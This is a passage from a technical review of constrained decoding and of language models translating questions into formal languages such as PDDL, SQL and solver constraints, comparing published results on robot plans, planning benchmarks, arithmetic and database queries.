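which here means 85% for `revenue` and 15% for `total_tax`. Sampling exactly from this distribution is intractable for real grammars, so practical methods approximate it, for example by drawing many samples and reweighting them. Another approximation multiplies each token's probability by an estimate of the chance that the rest of the output will be legal. With exact estimates, `total` would score $0.7 \times 0.05$ and `revenue` $0.2 \times 1$, which gives the same 85% and 15%. Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Ctrl*, use this method for robot plans, with a much simpler statistical model supplying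 the estimates.

### Invented names in robot plans and SQL

Meta-Ctrl is a good test of the premise because its evaluation counts invented names separately from other errors. Llama 3 8B received household tasks in two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. For some tasks it had to list the robot's actions, and for others the subgoals (intermediate states on the way to the goal). The figures are the shares of plans that named an object, action or state outside the task's vocabulary.

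| Task set | Tasks | Llama 3 8B alone | With Meta-Ctrl |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome, actions | 342 | 6.9% | 1.3% |
| VirtualHome, subgoals | 338 | 3.3% | 0% |
| BEHAVIOR, actions | 100 | 15.0% | 0% |
| BEHAVIOR, subgoals | 100 | 21.0% | 1.0% |

Yidou-Weng and colleagues trace the remaining cases to mismatched vocabularies in the software rather than a failure of the mask. Four VirtualHome plans used the action `PLUGIN`, which the prompt listed but the scoring program did not accept. In one BEHAVIOR task, Meta-Ctrl's own software renamed `t-shirt.1` to `shirt.1`.

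Greatly reducing invented names did not by itself produce good plans. Yidou-Weng and colleagues also tested an ordinary mask that enforced only the format and the vocabulary. On the VirtualHome action tasks, 23.6% of the plans that Llama 3 8B wrote alone ran, and 21.3% achieved the goal. With the ordinary mask, 97.3% ran but only 1.4% achieved the goal. The model tended to write the shortest legal plan, which did nothing useful. In a subgoal task to turn on a light, for example, it wrote only that the character is next to the light, which was already true. Most of the plans that would have failed with an error now ran without one and still missed the goal. On BEHAVIOR, the same mask changed the success rate by only two or three points.

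The full system adds rules about the actions themselves. It tracks whether the robot's hand is free and whether the dishwasher is open, and it does not let the plan end until the goal is reached. With these rules, success on the VirtualHome action tasks rose to 90.4%. The rules for BEHAVIOR are too strict and reject 17 of the benchmark's 100 reference plans for action tasks, so a mask that is complete for its grammar can still block a correct plan if the grammar is wrong.

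In SQL, the benefit is much smaller when the language model is already good. Arjmandi tested GRID on Spider, a benchmark of English questions about many databases. With a very small language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, the share of queries that ran rose from 31% to 57% and the share with the right result rose from 16% to 29%, though this test used only 100 questions. With the 7-billion version and 1,034 questions, the share that ran rose from 91.0% to 91.3% and the share with the right result from 52.9% to 53.7%. Both versions date from 2024, and current language models probably make even fewer of the mistakes that a mask can prevent.

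In most of the larger version's remaining failures, the query attached a real column to the wrong table. A mask that works from left to right cannot prevent this, because a SQL query lists its columns before its tables. The language model writes `SELECT c.price` before it writes the part of the query that defines `c`. GRID therefore checks the finished query, and if it finds such an error, it describes it to the language model and allows one more attempt. This raised the share of executable queries to 94.5% and the share with the right result to 55.2%.

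### Checking or compiling a finished text

Software can also enforce a vocabulary after the language model has finished. The model can then produce an illegal output, but that output fails visibly instead of turning into the nearest legal one.

*PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) applies such a check to data-processing tasks, such as reading a file, filtering its rows and saving the result. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, chooses from 25 prewritten operations and fills in their settings instead of writing the program itself. Software then makes seven checks, including whether each operation exists and whether its output has the right type for the next, and assembles the program from templates. PlanCompiler solved 278 of 300 tasks, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, writing ordinary Python, solved 202 and 187 respectively. A task counted as solved only if three separate runs all succeeded.

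The benchmark favours PlanCompiler, because Harikumar designed the tasks around its operations. About 45% of GPT-4.1's 98 failures occurred because it gave a column of counts a name such as `frequency` or `total` when the test required `count`, the name PlanCompiler's counting operation always uses. But even if all of those had counted as successes, GPT-4.1 would have solved only about 246 tasks.

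PlanCompiler's restrictions did not prevent 22 failures. In nine, the checks rejected the plan because the types did not match. The other 13 ran without an error message. The restrictions do not cover the SQL in one of the 25 operations, which accepts any query as a setting. The language model used this operation to count rows instead of choosing the counting operation, so the result had a column called `COUNT(*)` instead of `count`. This is a mild error, since the query itself was valid.

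Clinical forms are harder, because a permitted value can still have no basis in the text. *LLM StructCore* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes a system that fills in a 134-item form about patients with breathing difficulties. A language model first summarises the doctor's notes under nine headings. Ordinary code then converts the summary into the form, using only permitted values and writing "unknown" where the summary has nothing. Every form came out in the required format. On 80 English notes, using Mistral Large 3, the system filled in 236 items correctly, filled in 170 that should have been "unknown" and missed 128. About two in five of the values it entered were wrong.

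Some of these errors are misreadings, such as taking a mention of cancer screening as a sign of active cancer. Code that looks for supporting evidence can catch some of them. For active cancer, Zabolotnii required both a cancer term and a sign of current disease, such as chemotherapy, and false entries fell from 18 to 4. The code can also introduce invented premises. On the Italian notes, a programmer's rule that infers cardiovascular disease from a patient's medication led to 13 false entries. Zabolotnii attributes over 85% of errors to facts missing from the summary, which is hard to reconcile with results in which false entries outnumber missed items.

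### Do strict formats make language models reason worse?

The main objection to constrained output is that it may lose more right answers than it gains. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared answers that language models had to give in a format such as JSON or XML with answers they wrote freely, on tasks that included school mathematics problems and joining the last letters of several names. They reported that the models reasoned significantly worse under the format restrictions.

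Within months, Kurt disputed the finding in *Say What You Mean*, written for .txt, a company that sells software for structured output. Kurt argued that the prompts were poor, that the comparison was unfair and that a second language model had extracted the answers from the free text. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) endorses these criticisms and reports that Kurt showed these flaws explained most of the results for Llama 3 8B. However, it does not conclude that formats are harmless.

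Lee and colleagues separately measured the effects of asking for a format and enforcing it. They gave language models mathematics, science and logic problems under three conditions: no required format, a prompt that requested a format, and the same prompt plus a mask. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The averages for six open-weight (downloadable) language models were as follows.

| Condition | Right answers | Valid format |
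|---|---|---|
| No format requested | 61.5% | – |
| Format requested, no mask | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Format requested, with mask | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Most of the loss came from asking the model for the format. The mask greatly improved adherence to the format but lowered the score by another 1.6 points. This is evidence against distorted probabilities being the main problem, at least for formats that only affect how an answer is laid out.

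Newer commercial language models mostly avoided the loss. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did about as well or slightly better with a format as without one. GPT-5.4 nano also did well when the prompt only requested a format, and when a mask enforced JSON. But when a mask enforced XML, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points, and it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer should be. Lee and colleagues suggest that its training covered JSON and did not carry over to other grammars. So a language model that handles one format well may still fail in an unusual query language.

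Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with eleven open-weight language models released between 2024 and 2026. With the same prompt and required format, adding a mask generally kept the results about the same or improved them. The largest and most consistent gains came from masks that also restricted the answer, for example to exactly four letters when the task was to join the last letters of four names. But most of the models still did worse when they had to reason inside a JSON field. On the four-name task, Qwen3.5 9B averaged 77% that way, and 89.9% when it reasoned freely and a second step then extracted the answer under a mask.

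The usual remedy is therefore to leave the reasoning free and constrain only the final part. CRANE (2025), an early example by Banerjee and colleagues, proves that a language model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no room to reason first, can solve only a limited class of problems, roughly those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve. Lee and colleagues tested a simple version in which the language model answered freely and then rewrote its answer in the required format. Compared with writing in the format directly, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. Hidden reasoning before the visible output helped in 43 and hurt in 11.

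The switch from free to constrained output has to come at the right moment. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes freely until a trigger token turns on the mask. When that token appeared too early, it cut the reasoning short, and accuracy on the school mathematics problems fell by over 30%. Using only the end-of-text token as the trigger largely avoided this.

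These experiments are only partly relevant to formal models, because their constrained output contains the answer, and often the reasoning too, whereas with a query the database does the calculation. Lee and colleagues caution against applying their results to grammars that affect whether an output is correct, and cite work from 2025 in which masks improved the translation of sentences into logic. A language model still has to reason about what a question means before it can write a good query, so an unconstrained part of the output is useful there too. But the model could also work out the answer itself in that part, which would undermine the fifth premise.

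### Legal outputs with the wrong content

*Projectional Decoding* (Chen, Hernández López and Babikian, 2026) tested language models on a task close to the method described here. They had to turn questions about scenes of simple objects into short programs, which an engine ran to get the answers. With a grammar mask, all the programs were well formed. This raised the accuracy of the smallest language model, Qwen3 4B, from 2% to 28%, because it had rarely written a well-formed program without the mask. The accuracy of the 8B and 14B versions fell by about a percentage point, to 37.3% and 36.7%. Adding a mask that enforced rules such as "this operation needs a set" raised accuracy to 40.0% for the 8B version and 37.3% for the 14B version, so most of their answers were still wrong.

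Meta-Ctrl's 90.4% is weak evidence against this because its rules include the goal of each task. A simple search through the same rules, without a language model, achieved the goal in 83.8% of the VirtualHome action tasks, so the rules already contained most of the solution. Results were much weaker on BEHAVIOR, whose prompts state far fewer of the conditions that each action requires. There, 89% of Llama 3 8B's action plans ran with Meta-Ctrl but only 34% achieved the goal, while Claude Opus 4.8 achieved it in 74% without constraints.

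A fixed grammar for the `orders` table has to allow both `revenue` and `total_tax`, because a user may ask about either. To exclude the wrong column, the grammar would have to change with each question, and the system would first have to work out which column the question is about.

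## Whether translating a problem is easier than solving it

Choosing between `revenue` and `total_tax` is part of translation. The second premise of the argument is that translating a question is easier than answering it. Experiments from 2022 and 2023 supported this premise on almost every task researchers tried, but it became much less certain once language models learned to reason at length before replying. By 2026, translation did worse than direct answering in many tests on constraint problems, though it still did far better on large planning problems.

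### Why a description can be easier than a search

A standard test for planning software is BlocksWorld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of numbered blocks, one block at a time. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, use it to explain why translation should be the easier task. One of their problems starts with a single tower, which from top to bottom consists of blocks 1, 3, 5, 4 and 2. The goal is to have all five blocks on the table. In PDDL, the usual language for planning domains, the start and the goal look like this:

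```
(:init (arm-empty) (clear b1)
       (on b1 b3) (on b3 b5) (on b5 b4) (on b4 b2)
       (on-table b2))
(:goal (and (on-table b1) (on-table b2) (on-table b3)
            (on-table b4) (on-table b5)))
```

Each fact matches a phrase in the English description, such as "block 1 is on top of block 3". Five blocks can stand in 501 different arrangements. With ten blocks the description is about twice as long, but there are almost 59 million arrangements. More generally, if each fact mentions at most $r$ objects, the number of possible facts $|F|$ about $n$ objects grows like $n^r$. A state of the world makes each fact true or false, so the number of states $|S|$ can grow exponentially:

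$$|F| = \Theta(n^r), \qquad |S| \le 2^{|F|}$$

The language model only writes facts, and the planner searches through the states.

A problem with many states can still be easy. A solver can handle BlocksWorld without search by putting every block on the table and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most four actions per block. The tower above is a small enough problem that the plan, with eight actions, is shorter than the translation, with twelve facts.

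A long translation also has to be right everywhere. If it contains $m$ statements, and each is right with probability $q$ independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{all right}) = q^m$$

With $q = 0.99$, a translation with 10 statements is right 90% of the time, but one with 100 statements is right only 37% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a plan with many actions. Translation is therefore more reliable on long problems only if its individual steps are more reliable than the steps of a solution. In BlocksWorld they should be, because a language model can translate "block 3 is on top of block 5" without information about the other blocks, while the right tenth action depends on where the first nine left the blocks.

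Other problems are harder to put into exact code. *Natural Language Planning via Coding and Inference Scaling* (Amonkar, Le Bras and Zhang, 2025) includes a program that searches for a free hour in a working day when 9 to 10 is unavailable. The program excludes the busy hour with `start != 9`, which is correct for one-hour meetings that begin on the hour. But if the busy hour were 10 to 11 and the meeting lasted two hours, `start != 10` would let the solver book 9 to 11. Language models have also had less practice with PDDL and solver code than with ordinary Python, which is far more common in their training documents.

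### Arithmetic and algebra in 2022 and 2023

The best-known early test is *PAL: Program-aided Language Models* (Gao, Madaan et al., 2022). Codex, OpenAI's language model for code, wrote a short Python program for each problem, and an interpreter computed the result. The prompt contained a few worked examples without their answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Codex got 19.7% right when it answered directly, 65.6% when it wrote out its reasoning, and 72.0% when it wrote programs.

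Programs had a much bigger advantage over written reasoning when the numbers were large. Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 23.1% with written reasoning but was still 61.2% with programs. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the written reasoning was nearly the same for the small and the large numbers, so Codex had usually understood the problem and then miscalculated. They built much of the answer key for the large-number problems from PAL's programs, which may favour PAL, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 38 points.

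PAL hands over the arithmetic but not the whole solution. Codex still has to decide which operations to perform and in what order. He-Yueya, Poesia and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Math Word Problems by Combining Language Models With Symbolic Solvers*, give an example where this goes wrong. If Alice gives Bob 3 apples and then takes away half of what he has, he is left with 13. How many does he have now? The PAL program calculates $(13 + 3) \times 2 = 32$. It adds the 3 and then doubles, but working backwards from 13 means doubling first and then subtracting the 3. Their alternative is to write equations in the order of the text and let SymPy, a Python library for algebra, solve them:

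$$c = a + 3, \qquad d = c/2, \qquad d = 13$$

The solution is $a = 23$. Nobody had to work backwards to write these equations.

On 222 problems from algebra textbooks, Codex got 76.3% right with equations, 56.2% with programs and 47.9% with written reasoning. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, it got 69.4% right with equations, compared with 70.2% for programs using PAL's original prompt and 73.3% using a new one. Most grade-school problems give the quantities in the order a child would use them, so a program is a close translation of the text.

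These experiments also show how much the engine contributed, but the largest drops in accuracy overstate its contribution. When Codex had to solve its own equations, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 69.4% to 22.4%. Gao and colleagues report a similar accuracy, 23.2%, when Codex had to state a program's output itself. In both cases Codex gave the result immediately, with no room to calculate. A fair test would let the language model work through the same formal model step by step.

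### The same constraints with and without a solver

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran that test in *SatLM*. In their system, Codex writes constraints and the solver Z3 finds the answer. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly when Codex made one attempt at each. A dash means they did not test programs on that task.

| Problems | Written reasoning | Python program | Constraints and solver |
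|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 62.7 | 72.7 | 71.8 |
| GSM8K problems with systems of equations | 46.5 | 43.4 | 69.4 |
| Algebra textbooks | 53.6 | 52.3 | 77.5 |
| Family relations | 40.8 | 58.9 | 68.3 |
| Deduction from stated rules | 80.1 | 83.7 | 99.7 |
| Board-game rules | 60.7 | – | 79.4 |
| Law school admission test | 23.5 | – | 35.0 |

On the systems of equations, Ye and colleagues then kept the constraints and changed the solver. Z3 got 69.4% right. Codex got 54.5% right when it solved the constraints in written steps, and 26.6% when it gave the answer at once. Ordinary written reasoning, without constraints, got 46.5%. Of the 23 points by which SatLM beat written reasoning, about 8 therefore came from stating the problem carefully and 15 from using Z3. On GSM8K as a whole, the solver contributed 8.5 points, well below the 47 that He-Yueya's figures suggest.

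Most of the errors the solver prevented were planning errors. Ye and colleagues manually examined problems that Z3 solved and Codex did not, given the same constraints. On the systems of equations, 72.5% of Codex's mistakes were planning errors, such as manipulating an equation incorrectly, and the rest were arithmetic errors. An interpreter can prevent only the arithmetic errors, which explains why programs did no better than written reasoning on those problems.

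The law school questions show the limits of translation. Z3 draws no invalid inferences, so nearly all of the 65% that went wrong must involve constraints that misstated the question, did not run or took too long to solve. The questions state many conditions in dense prose, and a better solver would not have corrected constraints that misstated them.

Ye and colleagues also tried to measure directly which kind of formal model is easier to write, by comparing the probabilities Codex assigned to its own output in each format. Its constraints were about 2.7 times as probable as its programs on the systems of equations, but less probable than its programs on GSM8K. The more probable format was also the more accurate one on all three tasks they checked. This is evidence that a formal model is easier to write when it follows the text closely. The test compared two kinds of translation, so it does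 not show that translating a problem is easier than solving it.

Other systems from 2023 extended the approach to more engines. Logic-LM (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) uses four formal languages: logic programs for simple deduction, first-order logic, constraints over small sets of values, and Z3 formulas for analytical puzzles. Across five sets of logic problems, it improved on the language model's immediate answers by an average of 39.2% and on its answers after written reasoning by 18.4%. Its advantage grew with the number of reasoning steps, as expected if translating a problem is easier than solving it. Part of the gain may come from a repair step, in which the language model corrects its formulas after an error message. LINC combined language models with first-order theorem provers. In LLM+P, the language model described a planning problem in PDDL and a classical planner produced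 the plan.

### Language models that code poorly

The gains depended on a language model that could write good code. When Gao and colleagues tried PAL with text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI language model for general text, the model did worse with programs than with written reasoning. Its successors, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did better with programs. The quality of the language model also mattered in Ye and colleagues' tests, more than the choice between constraints and programs. Code-davinci-001, an earlier version of Codex, solved only 16.5% of the systems of equations with constraints and 15.5% with programs.

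Planning required even stronger language models. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024), Huang and Zhang asked language models to write an entire PDDL domain, including what each action requires and changes. GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 could do this, but Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, even in its largest version (405 billion parameters), could neither write the PDDL nor plan directly. Translation beat direct planning for many, but not all, combinations of language model and test. Huang and Zhang also warn that many tests describe their problems in template-like sentences, which makes translation look easier than it would be with ordinary writing.

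A small experiment with PAL shows how much translation depends on ordinary language. When the programs used names such as `a` and `b` instead of `money_initial` and `bagel_cost`, accuracy on word problems fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for written reasoning. Adding comments that explained each variable raised accuracy to 69.0%. Variable names and comments don't affect what the interpreter computes, so the difference must come from how the model writes the program. A formal language with terse or unfamiliar notation makes translation harder, even if its engine is excellent.

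Good results on well-known problems may also partly reflect memory. In *When Words Change the Model*, Pellegrino and Mauro (2025) point out that many standard constraint problems and their formal models are probably in the training data. A language model that has seen a problem with its formal model can reproduce the formal model without translating the problem.

### What reasoning models changed

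The experiments of 2022 and 2023 usually compared translation with solving the problem in a short chain of written steps. From late 2024, developers released reasoning models, which are language models trained to reason at length in writing before they reply. These models can try an answer, check it against the conditions and try another if it fails. This is a slow, informal kind of search, and search was the part of the work language models had been worst at.

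Amonkar, Le Bras and Zhang tested the effect on everyday planning in May 2025. They took 100 problems from each of three tasks: finding a meeting time that fits several calendars, ordering the cities of a trip so that direct flights connect them, and arranging to see friends in different parts of San Francisco. Eight language models either gave a plan directly, wrote a Python program that searched for one, or wrote constraints for Z3. Because a problem can have several valid plans, the researchers counted a plan as right if it met every condition, rather than comparing it with a reference answer.

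Writing a program often worked better than planning directly, but this depended on the model. DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length, did better with programs on calendar and meeting problems, but not on trip problems. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved all the calendar problems directly, so programs could not improve their results there. Translation did not save them work either. DeepSeek-R1 used more than twice as many reasoning tokens to write a Python program as to write a plan, partly because it still searched for the solution before writing the code.

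An analysis of DeepSeek-R1's failures shows why translation was not easier. Its Python programs rarely had syntax errors, while its Z3 programs had many. It generally called the solver correctly, but when a program ran and gave no plan or a wrong one, the cause was almost always a condition in the text that DeepSeek-R1 had left out or misstated.

The study's title and main finding later changed. In the March 2026 revision, *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues tested six language models on four benchmarks. Translation did worse than direct answering in 15 of the 24 model-benchmark combinations. Its accuracy also fell drastically as the problems became more complex, much as direct answering's did, even though a formal model is far smaller than the space of possible solutions.

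Several changes may account for the different result. The revision covers more tasks and fewer language models, and reasoning models had made direct answering stronger. The scoring also became more lenient. Where possible, the first version used constrained decoding to force output into JSON, a format in which many language models reason less well. Amonkar and colleagues later found that many failures of direct answering in meeting planning were violations of the required format, so they relaxed the format and used a small language model to clean up the outputs. This probably removed a disadvantage that had mainly affected direct answering.

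A score of 15 to 9 is weak evidence that solving is easier. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, solving would win at least 15 of the 24 about 15% of the time. Amonkar and colleagues write in one of the later versions that translation "consistently underperforms" solving, which is a stronger claim than this count supports. The result is much better evidence against a general advantage for translation, which the 2023 experiments had seemed to establish.

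Newer reasoning models still translate less accurately as problems grow. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. The share of correct programs fell from 70% on the smallest third of problems to 51% on the largest third for meeting planning, and from 90% to 78% for logic-grid puzzles. Unfamiliar languages also remained a problem, and many of Qwen's Z3 programs crashed because they called functions that do not exist. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) similarly states that language models can write simple formal models in one attempt but struggle with complex planning and reasoning problems.

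### Planning with a hundred blocks or a thousand children

The results are very different on large planning problems. Jiang and colleagues created 200 BlocksWorld problems with 5 to 100 blocks each. They supplied the PDDL description of the actions, so the language model had to write only the start and the goal. They tested two reasoning models, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, an older model that does not reason at length.

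At 30 blocks, none of the three models solved more than 20% of the problems when planning directly. With translation, Gemini 3 Flash was right every time, even at 100 blocks. Qwen2.5 stayed above 70% up to 80 blocks but dropped to 30% at 100. Most of its faulty translations had extra starting facts or missing goals. *Language Model Planners do not Scale, but do Formalizers?* (2026), an earlier version of the study, reports state spaces as large as $10^{165}$.

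Jiang and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5 the description one sentence at a time and joined the resulting lines of PDDL. Its accuracy at 100 blocks rose from 30% to 100%. Translation has an advantage over planning here because the language model can do it in small, independent pieces, whereas choosing the fiftieth action in a plan requires knowing the results of the first 49.

These percentages measure correct translations, not plans that a user received. The planner often ran out of time on the larger problems, so Jiang and colleagues compared each formal model with a reference version and counted an exact match as a solved problem. This is reasonable as a test of translation, since every problem had a solution. A real pipeline with the same planner would have returned some timeouts instead of plans. (A program that followed the simple recipe for BlocksWorld would not have needed much time,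 but general-purpose planners do not know the recipe.)

The tests also used descriptions that state the facts one by one, and real descriptions are often much shorter. Jiang and colleagues give the example of 10,000 blocks with all the even-numbered ones in one stack, which takes one sentence to describe in English but tens of thousands of lines in PDDL. They wrote 270 such problems in four planning domains. In one, ChildSnack, the goal is to make sandwiches and serve them to waiting children, some of whom cannot eat gluten. The description stays about the same length however many children there are.

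Direct planning failed almost completely on these problems. Ordinary translation also became unreliable because the language model had to write out every fact. In an additional test with 300 children, Gemini 3 Flash got 80% of the translations right and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 90%. With 1,000 children, neither could finish.

The remedy was to have the language model write a Python program that generated the PDDL, with a loop for each pattern in the description, instead of writing the PDDL directly. The best language models then translated correctly at every size in the main tests. The method also required less reasoning. On the complex problems in two domains, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used between 1.5 and nearly 4 times as many reasoning tokens when it had to write the facts out itself. The generator program can also be wrong, and a mistake in one loop can affect hundreds of facts at once. In ChildSnack,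 all of Qwen2.5's errors were in the loop that assigns children to the places where they wait.

Other comparisons in planning are mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kagitha and colleagues as a sign that translation can handle larger problems. They also cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which both translation and direct planning did poorly on large problems with additional constraints.

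### Where translation wins

The results for BlocksWorld and meeting planning seem to conflict, but the problems differ in whether translating or solving them takes the longer chain of dependent steps. A BlocksWorld description can be translated into PDDL phrase by phrase, while the plan can have hundreds of actions. In meeting planning, the answer is a short list of friends and times, and a reasoning model can check several such lists before it replies. The translation has to express travel times, the periods when each friend is free and minimum durations as exact conditions, and in Python it also has to include a search method.

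For reasoning models, translation is clearly better on BlocksWorld problems with 30 blocks or more, if the actions are already defined. Translation cannot improve accuracy much on calendar problems, because these language models already answer them almost perfectly. Between those cases the results vary with the task, and no test has found a general point at which translation becomes better. Any such point will also move as language models improve. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are the lighter versions of their developers' systems, and stronger language models may solve problems with many more than 30 blocks directly.

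Language models that code well but do not reason at length have the most to gain from translation, even on short problems. Codex improved on nearly every task in 2022 and 2023, and DeepSeek-V3 improved on two of three in 2025. Such models are also cheaper to run, so translation could be a worthwhile way to avoid paying for long reasoning. Models that code poorly gain little or do worse than when they answer directly.

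The best formal language is usually one that can follow the text of the problem closely. Python works well when the text gives the quantities in the order the calculation uses them, as in most grade-school arithmetic. Equations and constraints are better when the unknown comes first, as with Bob's apples, but the language model must be able to write the solver's syntax without inventing functions. If one sentence describes thousands of objects, the language model should write a program that generates the facts.

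## Questions answered by running a database query

A strong language model can sometimes solve a planning problem without a planner, but it cannot work out what a company sold last month by reasoning, because the figures are in the company's database and not in the model's training data. Unless the data fit in the prompt, a model that answers directly is guessing, so the useful comparison here is between different ways of translating questions into queries.

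### How correct arithmetic gives a wrong total

Suppose a shop keeps its orders in a table called `orders`:

| order_id | channel | status | amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | online | shipped | 120 |
| 2 | online | cancelled | 80 |
| 3 | store | shipped | 200 |
| 4 | online | shipped | 50 |

A second table, `parcels`, has one row per parcel. Order 1 went out in two parcels, orders 3 and 4 in one each, and order 2 in none. Someone asks, "What were our sales?" The shop's accountants count every shipped order from either channel, so the right answer is 370. A language model might write any of these queries:

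| Query | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE status = 'shipped'` | 370 | Correct |
| `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders` | 450 | Includes the cancelled order |
| `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders JOIN parcels USING (order_id)` | 490 | Counts order 1 once per parcel |
| `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE status = 'shipped' AND channel = 'online'` | 170 | Leaves out the store |
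| `SELECT SUM(sales) FROM orders` | Error | No such column |

None of these queries contains a number, so the language model cannot have invented any of the totals. The database added up real amounts correctly every time, but three of the four totals are wrong, and a user who sees only the totals cannot tell which ones.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev use a 2024 distinction by Qu and colleagues between schema errors and logic errors. A schema error is choosing the wrong table or column, while a logic error is combining the right ones in the wrong way. `SUM(sales)` is a schema error, and so is adding up `total_tax` when the user wants `revenue`, even though `total_tax` is a real column. The missing filter and the double-counted order are logic errors. The total of 170 is harder to classify, because the query would be right for a shop that uses "sales" to mean online sales, and the two tables don't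 show whether this shop does.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev report that schema errors caused over 80% of the failures to run among the queries Shen and colleagues examined. Logic errors seldom stop a query from running, so most of them produce no error message.

### Scores on large company databases

Choosing the right table is harder in large databases than tests on small ones suggest. Databases in the Spider benchmark average about 28 columns. Those in *Spider 2.0*, which Lei, Chen and colleagues released in 2024, come from real companies and often have more than a thousand. A system that solved 91.2% of the original Spider tasks solved only 21.3% of the new ones.

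Current language models do better, but reliable figures are hard to find. In *Spider-2.0-Lite*, a 2026 ranking by the vendor Interfaze, the company's own product is first with 52.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 is second with 50.6%. These scores are not directly comparable with the 21.3%, because the Lite tasks are a separate track. Scores from before October 2025 also need care, because the maintainers repaired the scoring software that month, according to the repository for XLANG AI's *Spider 2.0*.

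On BEAVER, a 2024 benchmark that uses query logs from private company databases, GPT-4o scored close to zero. Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, reports that the best score rose only to the low single digits when models received the right tables and columns. That help should have removed most schema errors, so the remaining failures were probably errors of logic. These results are too old to be good evidence about current language models.

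### Querying an ontology instead of tables

An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things a database covers and how they relate. In an insurance ontology, the relation `soldByAgent` might link a policy to an agent. Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023) tested whether GPT-4 would write better queries over an ontology than over tables in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*. They took 13 of the 199 tables in a standard insurance data model and wrote 43 questions about claims, policies and losses. For each question, GPT-4 wrote an SQL query from the table definitions and a query from the ontology in SPARQL, a language for querying networks of relations. It got 16.7% right in SQL and 54.2% in SPARQL.

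GPT-4 also made different kinds of mistakes in SQL than in queries over the ontology. In SQL, it invented columns, filtered on values that the database did not contain and joined tables incorrectly. It also chose columns that existed but were wrong. When asked for claim numbers, it returned the database's internal identifiers, 1 and 2, instead of the claim numbers, 12312701 and 12312702. Sequeda and colleagues found no invented names in the queries over the ontology. When those queries were wrong, they typically skipped a step between two things or followed a relation backwards.

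The experiment changed two things at once, so it does not show why the ontology helped. The ontology gave GPT-4 names and relations from the insurance business, and software from data.world, the researchers' employer, translated each SPARQL query into SQL using rules that people had written in advance. GPT-4 therefore no longer had to work out how to join the tables. When it wrote SQL directly, it did worst on questions that required many joins, and it got none right that needed more than four tables.

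Ontologies also allow software to check a query before running it. A follow-up study, *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (Allemang and Sequeda, 2024), describes a check that uses no language model. Suppose GPT-4 is asked to list the policies that each agent sold, and it writes a query in which the relation `soldByAgent` goes from an agent to a policy. The software looks up the relation in the ontology and finds that it must start from a policy. It then describes the mismatch in a sentence and sends that sentence and the query to GPT-4 for a rewrite. If the query still fails after three rewrites, the system returns "unknown", so the user can see that it failed.

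The table gives the percentages for both studies, with the last three columns describing the system with the check.

| Questions | Right, SQL | Right, ontology | Right, with check | Unknown | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 43 | 16.7 | 54.2 | 72.6 | 8.0 | 19.4 |
| Simple, up to 4 tables | 25.5 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 12.9 | 10.5 |
| Calculations, up to 4 tables | 37.4 | 66.9 | 75.1 | 6.0 | 18.9 |
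| Simple, 5 or more tables | 0 | 35.7 | 76.3 | 3.5 | 20.2 |
| Calculations, 5 or more tables | 0 | 38.5 | 60.6 | 8.4 | 31.0 |

Wrong answers fell by more than half, from 45.8% to 19.4%. The check probably stopped some right queries too, because only 42.9% of first attempts both passed it and gave the right answer, whereas 54.2% had been right in the earlier study without a check. (GPT-4's output varies between runs, which may explain part of the difference.)

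The check covers few of the possible errors. It ignores filters and subqueries, and it examines the returned columns only for internal identifiers. A check of this kind would pass all three queries that produced wrong totals in the shop example, since each uses real columns in permitted ways. The rewriting prompt also leaves out the user's question. Allemang and Sequeda argue that the faulty query already reflects the question, but if the query misrepresents it, GPT-4 cannot detect the error.

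*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) reports much less favourable results. Seven recent language models answered 210 questions about UniProt, a public protein database, three times each. A check using the database's published ontology flagged 18.9% of the wrong answers and 16.8% of the right ones, so a flag barely helped to distinguish them.

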